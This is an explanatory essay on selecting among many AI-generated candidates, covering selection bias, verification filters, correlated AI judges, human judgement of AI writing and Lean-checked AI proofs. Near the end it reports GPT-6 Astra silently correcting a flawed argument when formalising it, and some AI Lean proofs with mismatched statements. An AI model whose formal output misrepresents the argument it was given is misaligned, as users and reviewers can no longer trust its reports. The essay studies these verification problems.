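In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. This optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the corrected figures. If the true values are 1 apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. If they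 are 3 apart, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the chooser finds the best option 98% of the time.

If a score is true quality plus random error, the top score is on average $\sigma m(n)/\rho$ above the mean, while the winner's true quality is only $\rho\sigma m(n)$ above it. For the judges in the table, the good judge's favourite of four leaflets scores 1.29σ above the mean but is really 0.82σ above it, and the weak judge's favourite of a hundred scores 8.4σ above the mean but is really 0.75σ above it. Adding candidates increases the true gain and the gap between score and true quality in the same proportion.

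Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value the judge expected beforehand. In this model, the judge should keep a fraction $\rho^2$ of a score's lead over the average, which is 64% for the good judge and 9% for the weak one. If all the scores are equally reliable, the correction doesn't change which leaflet wins, but it may change whether the hospital should print it.

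If some scores are more reliable than others, the correction can also change the winner. Suppose the average leaflet scores 4 out of 7. One leaflet gets 6.5 from a single hurried reader, and another gets an average of 6.2 from three careful ones. If the correction keeps 30% of the first leaflet's lead over the average and 60% of the second's, their corrected scores are 4.75 and 5.32, so the second leaflet is the better choice.

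Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in small language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. In each round, the system tested four rewrites on a set of items and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 items, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on other items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

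Most rewrites after the first made performance worse, so an apparent improvement was often luck. Testing the starting and final versions on 64 fresh items removed the bias on average, though any single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Similarly, a hospital could ask someone who didn't help choose the winning leaflet to score it again.

Hu and Tang tried stricter acceptance rules to account for the curse, but none did better over whole runs than keeping the highest-scoring candidate. A correct estimate of the winner's quality prevents disappointment, but finding a better winner usually requires better information about the candidates.

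### When the score rewards the wrong thing

A second reader can correct random errors because their own errors will be different. A flaw in the criterion is harder to correct, since it favours the same candidates every time. Suppose the editor's score depends equally on quality and length, which are unrelated. The highest-scoring of twenty leaflets will on average be 1.3 standard deviations better than the average leaflet, but also 1.3 standard deviations longer. With a hundred leaflets, both figures rise to about 1.8.

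Hu and Tang link their results to "regressional Goodhart", which means that selecting on a proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal. If that gap is only a little extra length, the hospital still benefits from having more candidates. But if the proxy rewards something harmful, adding candidates can make the choice worse.

For example, suppose 2% of AI-written leaflets leave out the warning about ibuprofen, and that these always get the editor's top score because they are shorter and more reassuring. The chance that the editor chooses a dangerous leaflet is 8% with four drafts and 87% with a hundred. The editor's scores might match quality well on the other 98%, so a test on a few ordinary drafts probably wouldn't reveal the problem. This is another reason to reject unsafe drafts before comparing the rest for style.

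### The cost of finding a valid candidate

For a proof or a program, the main question is often whether a candidate is valid. If valid candidates are rare, experts may spend nearly all their time reading invalid ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an AI filter can reduce this work when an expert must still check everything that passes.

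Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of candidates that are valid. Let $a$ be the filter's false acceptance rate and $r$ its false rejection rate. Out of every candidate submitted, a share $p(1-r)$ is valid and passes, and a share $(1-p)a$ is invalid and passes. Dividing everything that passes by the valid part gives the number of reviews per valid candidate that reaches the expert:

$$\text{reviews per valid candidate} = \frac{p(1-r) + (1-p)a}{p(1-r)} = 1 + \frac{(1-p)\,a}{p\,(1-r)}$$

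Suppose 1% of 10,000 candidate proofs are valid. Without a filter, experts read 100 proofs for every valid one. A filter that accepts $a$ = 10% of invalid proofs and rejects $r$ = 5% of valid ones passes 990 of the 9,900 invalid proofs and 95 of the 100 valid ones, so the experts read about 11 proofs for every valid one. If half the proofs were valid, the same filter would only reduce that number from 2 to about 1.1.

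The formula leaves out the value of the valid candidates that the filter rejects. A stricter filter with $a$ = 1% and $r$ = 50% needs only about 3 reviews per valid proof, but it loses half of the valid proofs. That may be acceptable for leaflets, where another good draft is easy to get, but not for the only correct proof of an important theorem. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on false rejections and look for the filter that rejects the most invalid candidates within that limit. They call this *one-sided verification*.

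The OSVERIFY filter is based on the idea that checking a suspected error is easier than finding one. It splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and asks a model to list possible errors in each. Then it repeatedly asks a model whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The filter rejects the solution if enough of these checks confirm a serious error.

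Nie and colleagues tested this on three sets of mathematical solutions whose validity was known. They used fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for the model doing the checking. For comparison, they also asked the same model 16 times whether the whole solution was valid and counted the votes. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected with the open model gpt-oss-120b, while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones.

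| Test set | Voting | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVERIFY left experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than voting did, and 57% fewer after the researchers trained the model that checks suspected errors. The best Putnam100 result is close to that of the filter in the example above. On the research problems, though, the trained filter passed more than a third of the invalid solutions. If it performed the same way on a set of proofs of which only 1% were valid, experts would read about 40 proofs for each valid one.

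These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's rejection threshold using the same solutions they tested it on. In a fairer test on the Putnam problems, they set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions. OSVERIFY then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected none. Differences in style might still have helped the filter on Putnam100, because the valid solutions were official ones and the invalid ones came from AI models. Hard2Verify doesn't have this problem, because AI models wrote all its solutions.

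The researchers also tried OSVERIFY on current research, using stronger models. It found mistakes in each of a set of 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions held after corrections. The filter therefore has to judge how serious an error is, because rejecting every paper with a real mistake would have thrown out 11 correct main results. OSVERIFY also checked candidate proofs for an AI system that proved three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a major area of modern mathematics.

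### What a filter adds to an imperfect evaluator

The formula counts reviews but assumes that the expert's verdict is always right. Suppose instead that the evaluator accepts 90% of valid proofs and 5% of invalid ones. These rates are invented, and how accurately people judge truth in practice is a separate question. For the same 10,000 proofs, the results would be:

| | Valid | Invalid | Share valid |
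|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Passed by the filter | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| Accepted by the evaluator without a filter | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Accepted by the evaluator after the filter | 86 | 50 | 63% |

Without a filter, an evaluator who correctly rejects 95% of invalid proofs still accepts more invalid proofs than valid ones, because so many of the proofs are invalid. Filtering the proofs first raises the valid share of accepted proofs from about 15% to about 63%, and the evaluator reads 1,085 proofs instead of 10,000.

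This calculation assumes that the filter and the evaluator make independent errors. But an invalid proof that passes the filter is probably more convincing than most, so it may also be more likely to fool a person. If the evaluator accepted 20% of the invalid proofs that passed the filter, instead of 5%, only about 30% of the final pile would be valid. In the worst case, the filter would pass every invalid proof that the evaluator would have accepted. The final pile would then be no better than without the filter, though the evaluator would have read far fewer proofs.

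### Drawing candidates from several models

Using several models can increase the spread of quality, $\sigma$. Suppose each of four models writes leaflets whose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5. Variances add, so the pooled leaflets have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 0.25}$, or about 1.12, and the editor's gain rises by about 12%. Pooling is most useful when nobody knows which model is best for the task. An editor who did know would usually do better to take all the leaflets from that model, since its higher average would outweigh the lost spread.

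Pooling adds less if the models tend to write the same thing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get a similarity close to 1. Within one model, answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of the models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity.

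Some of the measured similarity is expected, because answers to the same request share a topic and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined responses from the original study. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared topic and format explain only part of the similarity.

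Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted the metaphors for time by what they compared it to. Of the responses from 43 models, 90.2% used a river. That share is high, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a usable set of human answers for comparison.

Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4's product ideas were more similar to one another than students' ideas were, and data from three earlier studies showed the same pattern. Yet the quality of GPT-4's ideas varied about as much as that of the students' ideas. Similar ideas can still differ a lot in quality. For someone who needs a single winner, the spread in quality matters most, so lower diversity may do little harm. Lower diversity is a bigger concern for a company that wants to develop ten different products, or for a hospital whose models all leave out the same warning, because its editor then has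 no draft with the warning to choose.

Some simple changes make the candidates more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Terwiesch and colleagues increased diversity by pooling ideas from different companies' models and by giving the models different personas or design constraints. Generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100 also covered more of the range of possible ideas, almost as much as people did, though some areas that students had explored were still hard for AI to reach.

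### Using several models as judges

Several AI judges can correct one another's mistakes only if they make different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one of these models marked another's answers, it tended to accept wrong answers that it would also have given.

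A formula from survey statistics turns this overlap into an effective number of judges. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $c$, they are worth about

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,c}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven model families. They judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring the total above 2.6.

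The majority vote of the nine judge models was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single model (71.8%). On a second set of questions, the best model was right 84.2% of the time and the majority 77.7%. Kohli estimates that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time on the first set if the judges had made independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

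Copies of the same model are even less useful as a panel. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten agents running on one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different companies' models doesn't necessarily help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, so by the formula the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. In a mathematics example from Nie and colleagues, OSVERIFY found a mistake in a draft paper that twelve rounds of AI review, using models from two companies, had missed. The way a judge searches for errors may therefore matter more than the number of judges.

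Models can make the same errors without being alike. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) points out that two models will often fail together because some questions are hard, so any measure of excess agreement depends on how the researcher accounts for difficulty. Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the first set of questions. However, the questions that are hard for models may not be the ones that people disagree on. The cause hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to trust a unanimous panel of nine models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent votes would be, whether the models share training data or the question is hard.

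### Sorting a pool of candidates before people read it

A large pool may contain good but unusual candidates that a person would never reach. Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) describe a method for finding them in *Reach Into The CHOIR*. They asked nine models for ranked lists of up to 25 answers to each of Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, repeated this many times with different settings, and grouped answers that meant the same thing. This shows which answers are common and which are rare but recur. A rare answer that recurs is less likely to be a random slip, although it isn't necessarily good.

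On 93 of the 100 requests, the models agreed more than chance would predict. But when asked to go beyond their first instincts, they gave lists in which more than half of the ideas were new for 65 of the requests. A simple classifier was still right 88% of the time about which of the nine models had produced a set of lists. Different models therefore add some different candidates, but an editor who asks each model for only one answer may not see them.

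For 12 of the requests, Wigler and Tsfasman then had two groups of AI judges choose the best candidates without knowing the candidates' sources. Only one group judged in the role of invented personas. The two groups had the same favourite on 7 of the 12 requests. When 25 people made their own choices, they picked the persona judges' favourite 37.3% of the time and the other group's favourite 28.3% of the time. This suggests that giving the judges personas may help a little, but the test is small, and the judges' agreement with one another could come from shared errors.

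Wigler and Tsfasman present the method as a way to make a shortlist for people to check, and they haven't shown that it leads to better final choices. A shortlist saves reading time even if the AI judges are poor. But if their scores are unrelated to quality, the best leaflet on a shortlist of ten will on average be no better than the best of ten picked at random.

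## Whether people can pick the better piece of creative work

An evaluator gains more from extra candidates when the evaluator's scores follow quality more closely. There is no separate measure of quality for a short story or a painting to check those scores against, so researchers compare judges with one another, often trained judges with members of the public, and hide who made each work.

### Trained writers and general readers

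In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. For each author they received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a summary of what the passage should contain. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions. Pairing each human passage with an AI one gave 150 pairs.

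The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Each tuned model wrote one passage, and the researchers paired it with each of three human imitations of the same author, giving 90 more pairs. Three of the 28 writers and about 20 college-educated general readers, from a group of 516, judged each pair. No writer judged their own work, and the researchers didn't tell the judges which passages came from AI. Judges chose the better-written passage in one task, and in another they saw the author's original and chose the imitation closer to its style.

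The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look more lopsided than they were. For example, its odds ratio of 0.13 means the trained writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. The table converts the other results the same way.

| | Writers choosing AI | Writers' kappa | Readers choosing AI | Readers' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, quality | 27% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.08 |
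| Prompted AI, style | 29% | 0.58 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 58% | 0.67 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 74% | 0.54 | 80% | 0.26 |

These kappas mean that when judging the quality of the prompted passages, two trained writers chose the same passage about 77% of the time and two general readers about 55%. One general reader's choice is therefore a very weak predictor of another's.

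*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to report the same expert experiment, with the same numbers of writers and pairs, so it doesn't independently confirm the experts' results. It adds 131 lay judges and counts the majority vote on each pair. When the AI was only prompted, experts preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of pairs and lay judges in 44.0%. After the AI was fine-tuned, experts preferred its passage for quality in 62.2% of pairs and lay judges in 68.9%.

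The judges also explained their choices. Lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. Experts wrote more and discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery and what a detail revealed about a character. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace. It is reasonable to dislike long sentences, but Wallace was known for them, so someone judging how well the passage matched his style should have counted them in its favour.

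### Why the trained writers changed sides

Experts more often preferred the fine-tuned AI's passages to the human ones. This refutes, at least for short imitations, the common claim that experts can always tell good human writing from a machine's, though the results for prompted AI fit that claim. The experts' agreement about quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67 with fine-tuned AI, so they were seeing a difference between the passages rather than guessing.

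The main change was in the AI's writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more machine-like. Clichés explained about 16% of that link, and the three stylistic features the researchers measured together explained about a quarter. Most of what the experts disliked is still unidentified, but fine-tuning seems to have removed much of it.

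The tuned models had an advantage because they had trained on an author's complete works, while the writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they had already read. The writers were also imitating the author. A model that imitates Kazuo Ishiguro better than a graduate student does may still be unable to write a novel as good as his.

A passage of 450 words hardly tests plot or structure. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. But FlowingData, a website about data and design, points out that short, isolated passages don't need sustained coherence. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) adds that an AI model chose the quiz's human passages, and that some of them were not especially good.

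### Judging thirty pages instead of one

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer texts. Fifteen keen readers compared excerpts from published English translations of 15 recent novels with AI translations that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 drafted and revised. Each excerpt was about 8,000 words, or 30 pages, and two readers compared the versions of each book without knowing which was which.

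After reading both versions, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases (63%), which could be chance. At least a day later, they compared the same excerpts in chunks of about 300 words and preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases (68%), which is statistically significant. The shares are similar, so the second result is firmer mainly because it rests on many more judgements.

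The AI translations were more uneven than the human ones. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the AI chunks, compared with 12% of the human chunks. An evaluator who samples one good page of an AI translation could therefore easily miss the bad ones. Results also varied by book, with readers preferring the AI version in 4% of the chunks of one novel and 88% of the chunks of another.

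Each book had two readers, and they preferred the same version overall for only 6 of the 15 books, slightly fewer than expected by chance. On individual chunks they agreed 64% of the time, and 80% of the time when both thought one version was much better. People seem to agree more about whether a paragraph is good than about which of two long texts they would rather keep reading.

### Recognising the source is a different skill

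Ferstler and colleagues also asked readers which translation was the AI's. Readers answered correctly in 17 of 30 comparisons, about as often as if they had guessed. In 28 of the 30, they believed the version they preferred was the human one, including all 11 in which they preferred the AI's. Readers apparently decided which version was worse and assumed a machine had written it. Some also relied on mistaken beliefs about AI, such as that it avoids swearing.

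The same habit could explain an odd result from Villanova University, where Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg compared three published short stories with three by ChatGPT. Readers rated the ChatGPT stories higher. When other participants read one story of each kind and guessed which was which, about 40% were right in one experiment and 52% in another, according to LiFO's *Έρευνα*, a Greek news report. If people tend to prefer the AI story and assume that the better story is human, they will guess wrong more than half the time.

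Most other studies also find that people tell AI text from human text at close to chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people correctly identified AI-written self-descriptions 50% to 52% of the time. It also cites work in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Professional experience with texts doesn't help much. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

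People who often write with AI are an exception. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a study in which the majority vote of five such people misjudged only 1 of 300 nonfiction articles. People therefore seem to learn to recognise AI text by using AI rather than by reading literature. In the Villanova study, familiarity with literature hardly helped, but experience with AI helped a little.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) compared short opinion pieces by two groups of writers. All 21 writers had access to a chatbot, and most pasted in at least one of its answers almost word for word. The only difference between the groups was that Tabach had warned one that a detection tool would scan their work. Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of pieces, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. In 1,999 comparisons, the judges chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time.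 That figure isn't a detection rate, because writers in both groups could use the chatbot.

One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked that writer's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. This suggests people can often spot wholly human writing beside mostly pasted text, though the evidence comes from only one writer. Without that writer, the warned group's share falls to 52%.

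Long sessions may make detection worse. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news texts, accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items but fell after about 30, as participants increasingly called everything fake. Tabach found no decline, but the judges in that study averaged only eight pairs each.

Judges can recognise good writing without recognising that it was AI-generated. According to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, readers accused three of the five winning stories in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of being AI-generated. A detection tool also flagged them, but a check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. If the accusations are right, the judges didn't detect the AI writing, but they may still have chosen the best stories.

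### What an AI label changes

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans gave people identical pieces of creative writing and varied only what they said about the author. Across 16 experiments with 27,491 people, ratings fell when readers believed that AI had written the text or helped to write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Describing the AI in more human terms or as a collaborator didn't reliably reduce the drop. Readers thought work attributed to AI was less authentic, which seems to explain much of the drop.

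An effect of that size can change which candidate wins. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions, then asked 556 people and 13 AI models which passage better matched a named style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones and some saw them swapped.

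| Share choosing GPT-4's passage | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

People preferred GPT-4's version when they didn't know the source, but correct labels removed that preference. The gap between correct and swapped labels was 14 percentage points for people and 34 for the AI models, so hiding the source matters even more when a model is judging.

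Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had 254 people read a very short AI-written story credited to a human, an AI or no one, and found no reliable effect on ratings. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, a drop of about 4%. The study was too small to detect an effect of that size, so it is only weak evidence that an AI label doesn't lower ratings. Readers typically guessed that the story took about two and a half hours to write when it was credited to a human and six minutes when it was credited to an AI, and those who guessed longer times tended to enjoy it more.

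Labels may affect opinions more than behaviour. Researchers writing in Stuff (2025) describe an experiment with more than 650 people, who said they preferred stories by humans but mostly spent as much time and money on a story labelled as AI-generated.

Much of the research on images is also about labels. A meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), found that knowing AI was involved slightly lowered people's responses to how a work looked and how it made them feel, and had a moderate effect on the meaning they found in it. The bias varied in size with people's age and the style of the art. Experience with art may not protect people against this bias. A student thesis, *The Role of Artwork Origin and Art Experience in Aesthetic Evaluation*, cites a 2025 study in which people who had seen more art were influenced more by what they were told about a work.

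### Where people and models part on creativity

*Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI ratings of 1,103 ideas that people had proposed for solving business problems and saving water. Three trained evaluators and six AI models rated every idea, and the models' average rating correlated at 0.50 with the evaluators' average. If the evaluators' ratings are treated as true quality, a judge with that correlation gets half the possible gain from choosing among many candidates. Averaging the six models was no better than using the best one, GPT-4.1 mini, whose correlation was 0.52.

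The researchers also asked the models how important each of 26 standards was. Earlier research had found that people use all 26 to judge creativity. On average, the models treated 17 as important, including every standard related to novelty. They gave little weight to an idea's context, such as whether it came from a known brand or was fashionable.

The models' ratings showed the same pattern. In another experiment, with 1,195 people, information of this kind about 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter significantly changed people's ratings but barely changed the models'. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know what will sell should probably care about fashion, but an engineer choosing the most original design may prefer a judge that ignores it. Most of the six models were small and cheap, so stronger ones may behave differently.

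It seems strange that a brand name didn't affect models' judgments when an AI label affected them so strongly. The difference may be entirely due to the two studies using different models and tasks. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned people's prejudice against AI art from their training data. The same data may contain no equally clear opinion about brands.

AI judges can also choose differently from the people the work is for. Ferstler and colleagues scored translations in three automatic ways, one of which used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge. All three scored the AI translations higher, although readers preferred the human ones.

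### Whose taste should count

Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue for recruiting experts to judge writing, because experts agree with one another far more than lay judges do. The experts could also point to the lines that decided their choice. Hume, who wanted practised critics to set the standard of taste, would probably have agreed. But the 28 experts were all writers aged 25 to 35, mostly from a few similar programmes, and some of their agreement may reflect what those programmes teach.

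The case for relying on the public's judgment is strongest when the question is what people will buy. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to know whether AI imitations could take sales from the authors whose books trained the models, and they argue that general readers better represent book buyers. If those readers prefer the imitation, the author may lose sales whatever other writers think of it. Even so, a kappa of 0.08 means that the public has no single taste, and its average preference combines the preferences of people who want quite different things.

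Ferstler and colleagues take a third position, that disagreement is part of literary judgement. They think readers share some sense of whether a text is well made but differ in what they want from it. This position seems the most useful of the three because it lets different people answer different questions. Trained judges can better tell whether an imitation sounds like Wallace, while the intended readers know better whether they want to keep reading. For the hospital leaflet, being "easier to follow" is almost all that matters, so patients' taste should count for more than a novelist's.

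Others object to blind judging altogether. Gautam Mehra, the founder of a firm that helps manufacturers choose AI suppliers, argues in The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine* that a passage's history and authorship are part of its value. If so, readers who lower their rating of a story after learning that AI wrote it aren't making a mistake. The argument is persuasive for a memoir, where it matters that someone lived through the events, but it doesn't help an editor choose among twenty AI drafts, since they all have the same kind of author.

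### What a majority vote loses

After the experiment, one of the trained writers admitted that they had perhaps chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique or something newer". If many judges do this, a majority vote will favour work that is easy to like at once.

Voting can also reduce variety even when every judge chooses sincerely. Suppose 60% of a magazine's readers prefer plain stories and 40% prefer ornate ones. If the magazine fills each of ten places by majority vote, it will print ten plain stories and give 40% of its readers none of the kind they prefer. Printing six plain stories and four ornate ones would serve both groups. AI-generated candidates tend to resemble one another, so the pool may contain only a few ornate stories, and the loss of variety is greater.

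A simple vote also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one piece over another, so a story that a third of readers love can lose to one that the rest mildly prefer. In the translation study, the human version won 68% of all chunk comparisons but 79% of those where the reader had a strong preference.

Majority voting would probably also discard work that people come to like only later. Most of these experiments recorded opinions soon after a first reading, and none asked the same readers again months later, so nobody knows how much such work would be lost. Defenders of majority voting could reasonably reply that most stories people dislike at first are bad. Researchers could test this by having the same people reread both passages after six months and choose again. If difficult passages gained votes the second time, a first vote would be a poor way to choose among them.

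Trained writers agree with each other much more than general readers do, so ten writers who each picked a favourite story from a large pool would probably choose a less varied set than ten general readers would.

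## Whether people can tell which outputs are true

A judgment about whether a proof or a statement about a drug is correct can be wrong, unlike a preference between two stories, so researchers can count evaluators' mistakes. Many people expect few mistakes because checking an answer seems easier than finding it. In factoring, for example, one multiplication confirms that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, while finding the factors by hand takes much longer. If all AI work were like this, a few people could check the output of thousands of models.

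The factors are easy to check because multiplying them shows whether the answer is right. If a model instead answers, correctly, that 8,053 has no factors other than 1 and itself, the obvious way to check is to try dividing by every prime number up to 89, which is also how someone would find the answer. The claim that a hospital leaflet leaves out no important warning is more like the claim about 8,053. Whether checking is easier than making depends on what comes with the output, which may be a proof that a computer can follow, an answer someone has already worked out, a set of tests, or just a well-written report.

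### Proofs that a computer can check

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Nobody could read all of it, but the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day.

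A bug in the kernel could let a false step through, so the certification didn't rely on a single program. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The central theorems also depend only on the three standard axioms. This matters because the author of a Lean proof can add axioms, and some axioms would make any statement provable.

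The kernel checks that a proof establishes the theorem as typed, but people still have to judge whether the typed theorem is the one they meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, an open problem, but mistakenly defines a prime as any whole number above 1. The theorem becomes trivial, since every even number above 2 is 2 plus a whole number above 1, and the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines.

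For the Riemann hypothesis, people only had to judge a short formal statement and the definitions it uses, which was a small job compared with reading the proof. Mathlib already contained the statement, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes as part of a larger project. That paper was written well before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have worded the statement to suit one. Two independent tools later confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Other proofs have been prepared less carefully. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that some of OpenAI's Lean proofs had statements that didn't match the problem or rested on nonstandard assumptions.

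A correct Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that a written version of the same proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a flawed argument that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The argument factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but the correct factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model produced a correct proof with the right factors. A user who saw only that Lean accepted the file might conclude that the original argument was sound.

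The researchers found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument. These mismatches don't affect the main theorem, which the Lean code proves by itself. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative lemma has to verify the written argument, because the Lean code doesn't prove that version.

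Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in written mathematics is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no computer can solve. No method can therefore work on every text, but the proof doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the lemma with the Lean code, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. They had told it which lemma worried them, so the task was much easier than checking the whole paper.

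### Certainty without understanding

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all its arguments either. Researchers are trying to turn the code into shorter explanations that specialists can follow, according to Techno-Science. Someone may also find a much shorter proof.

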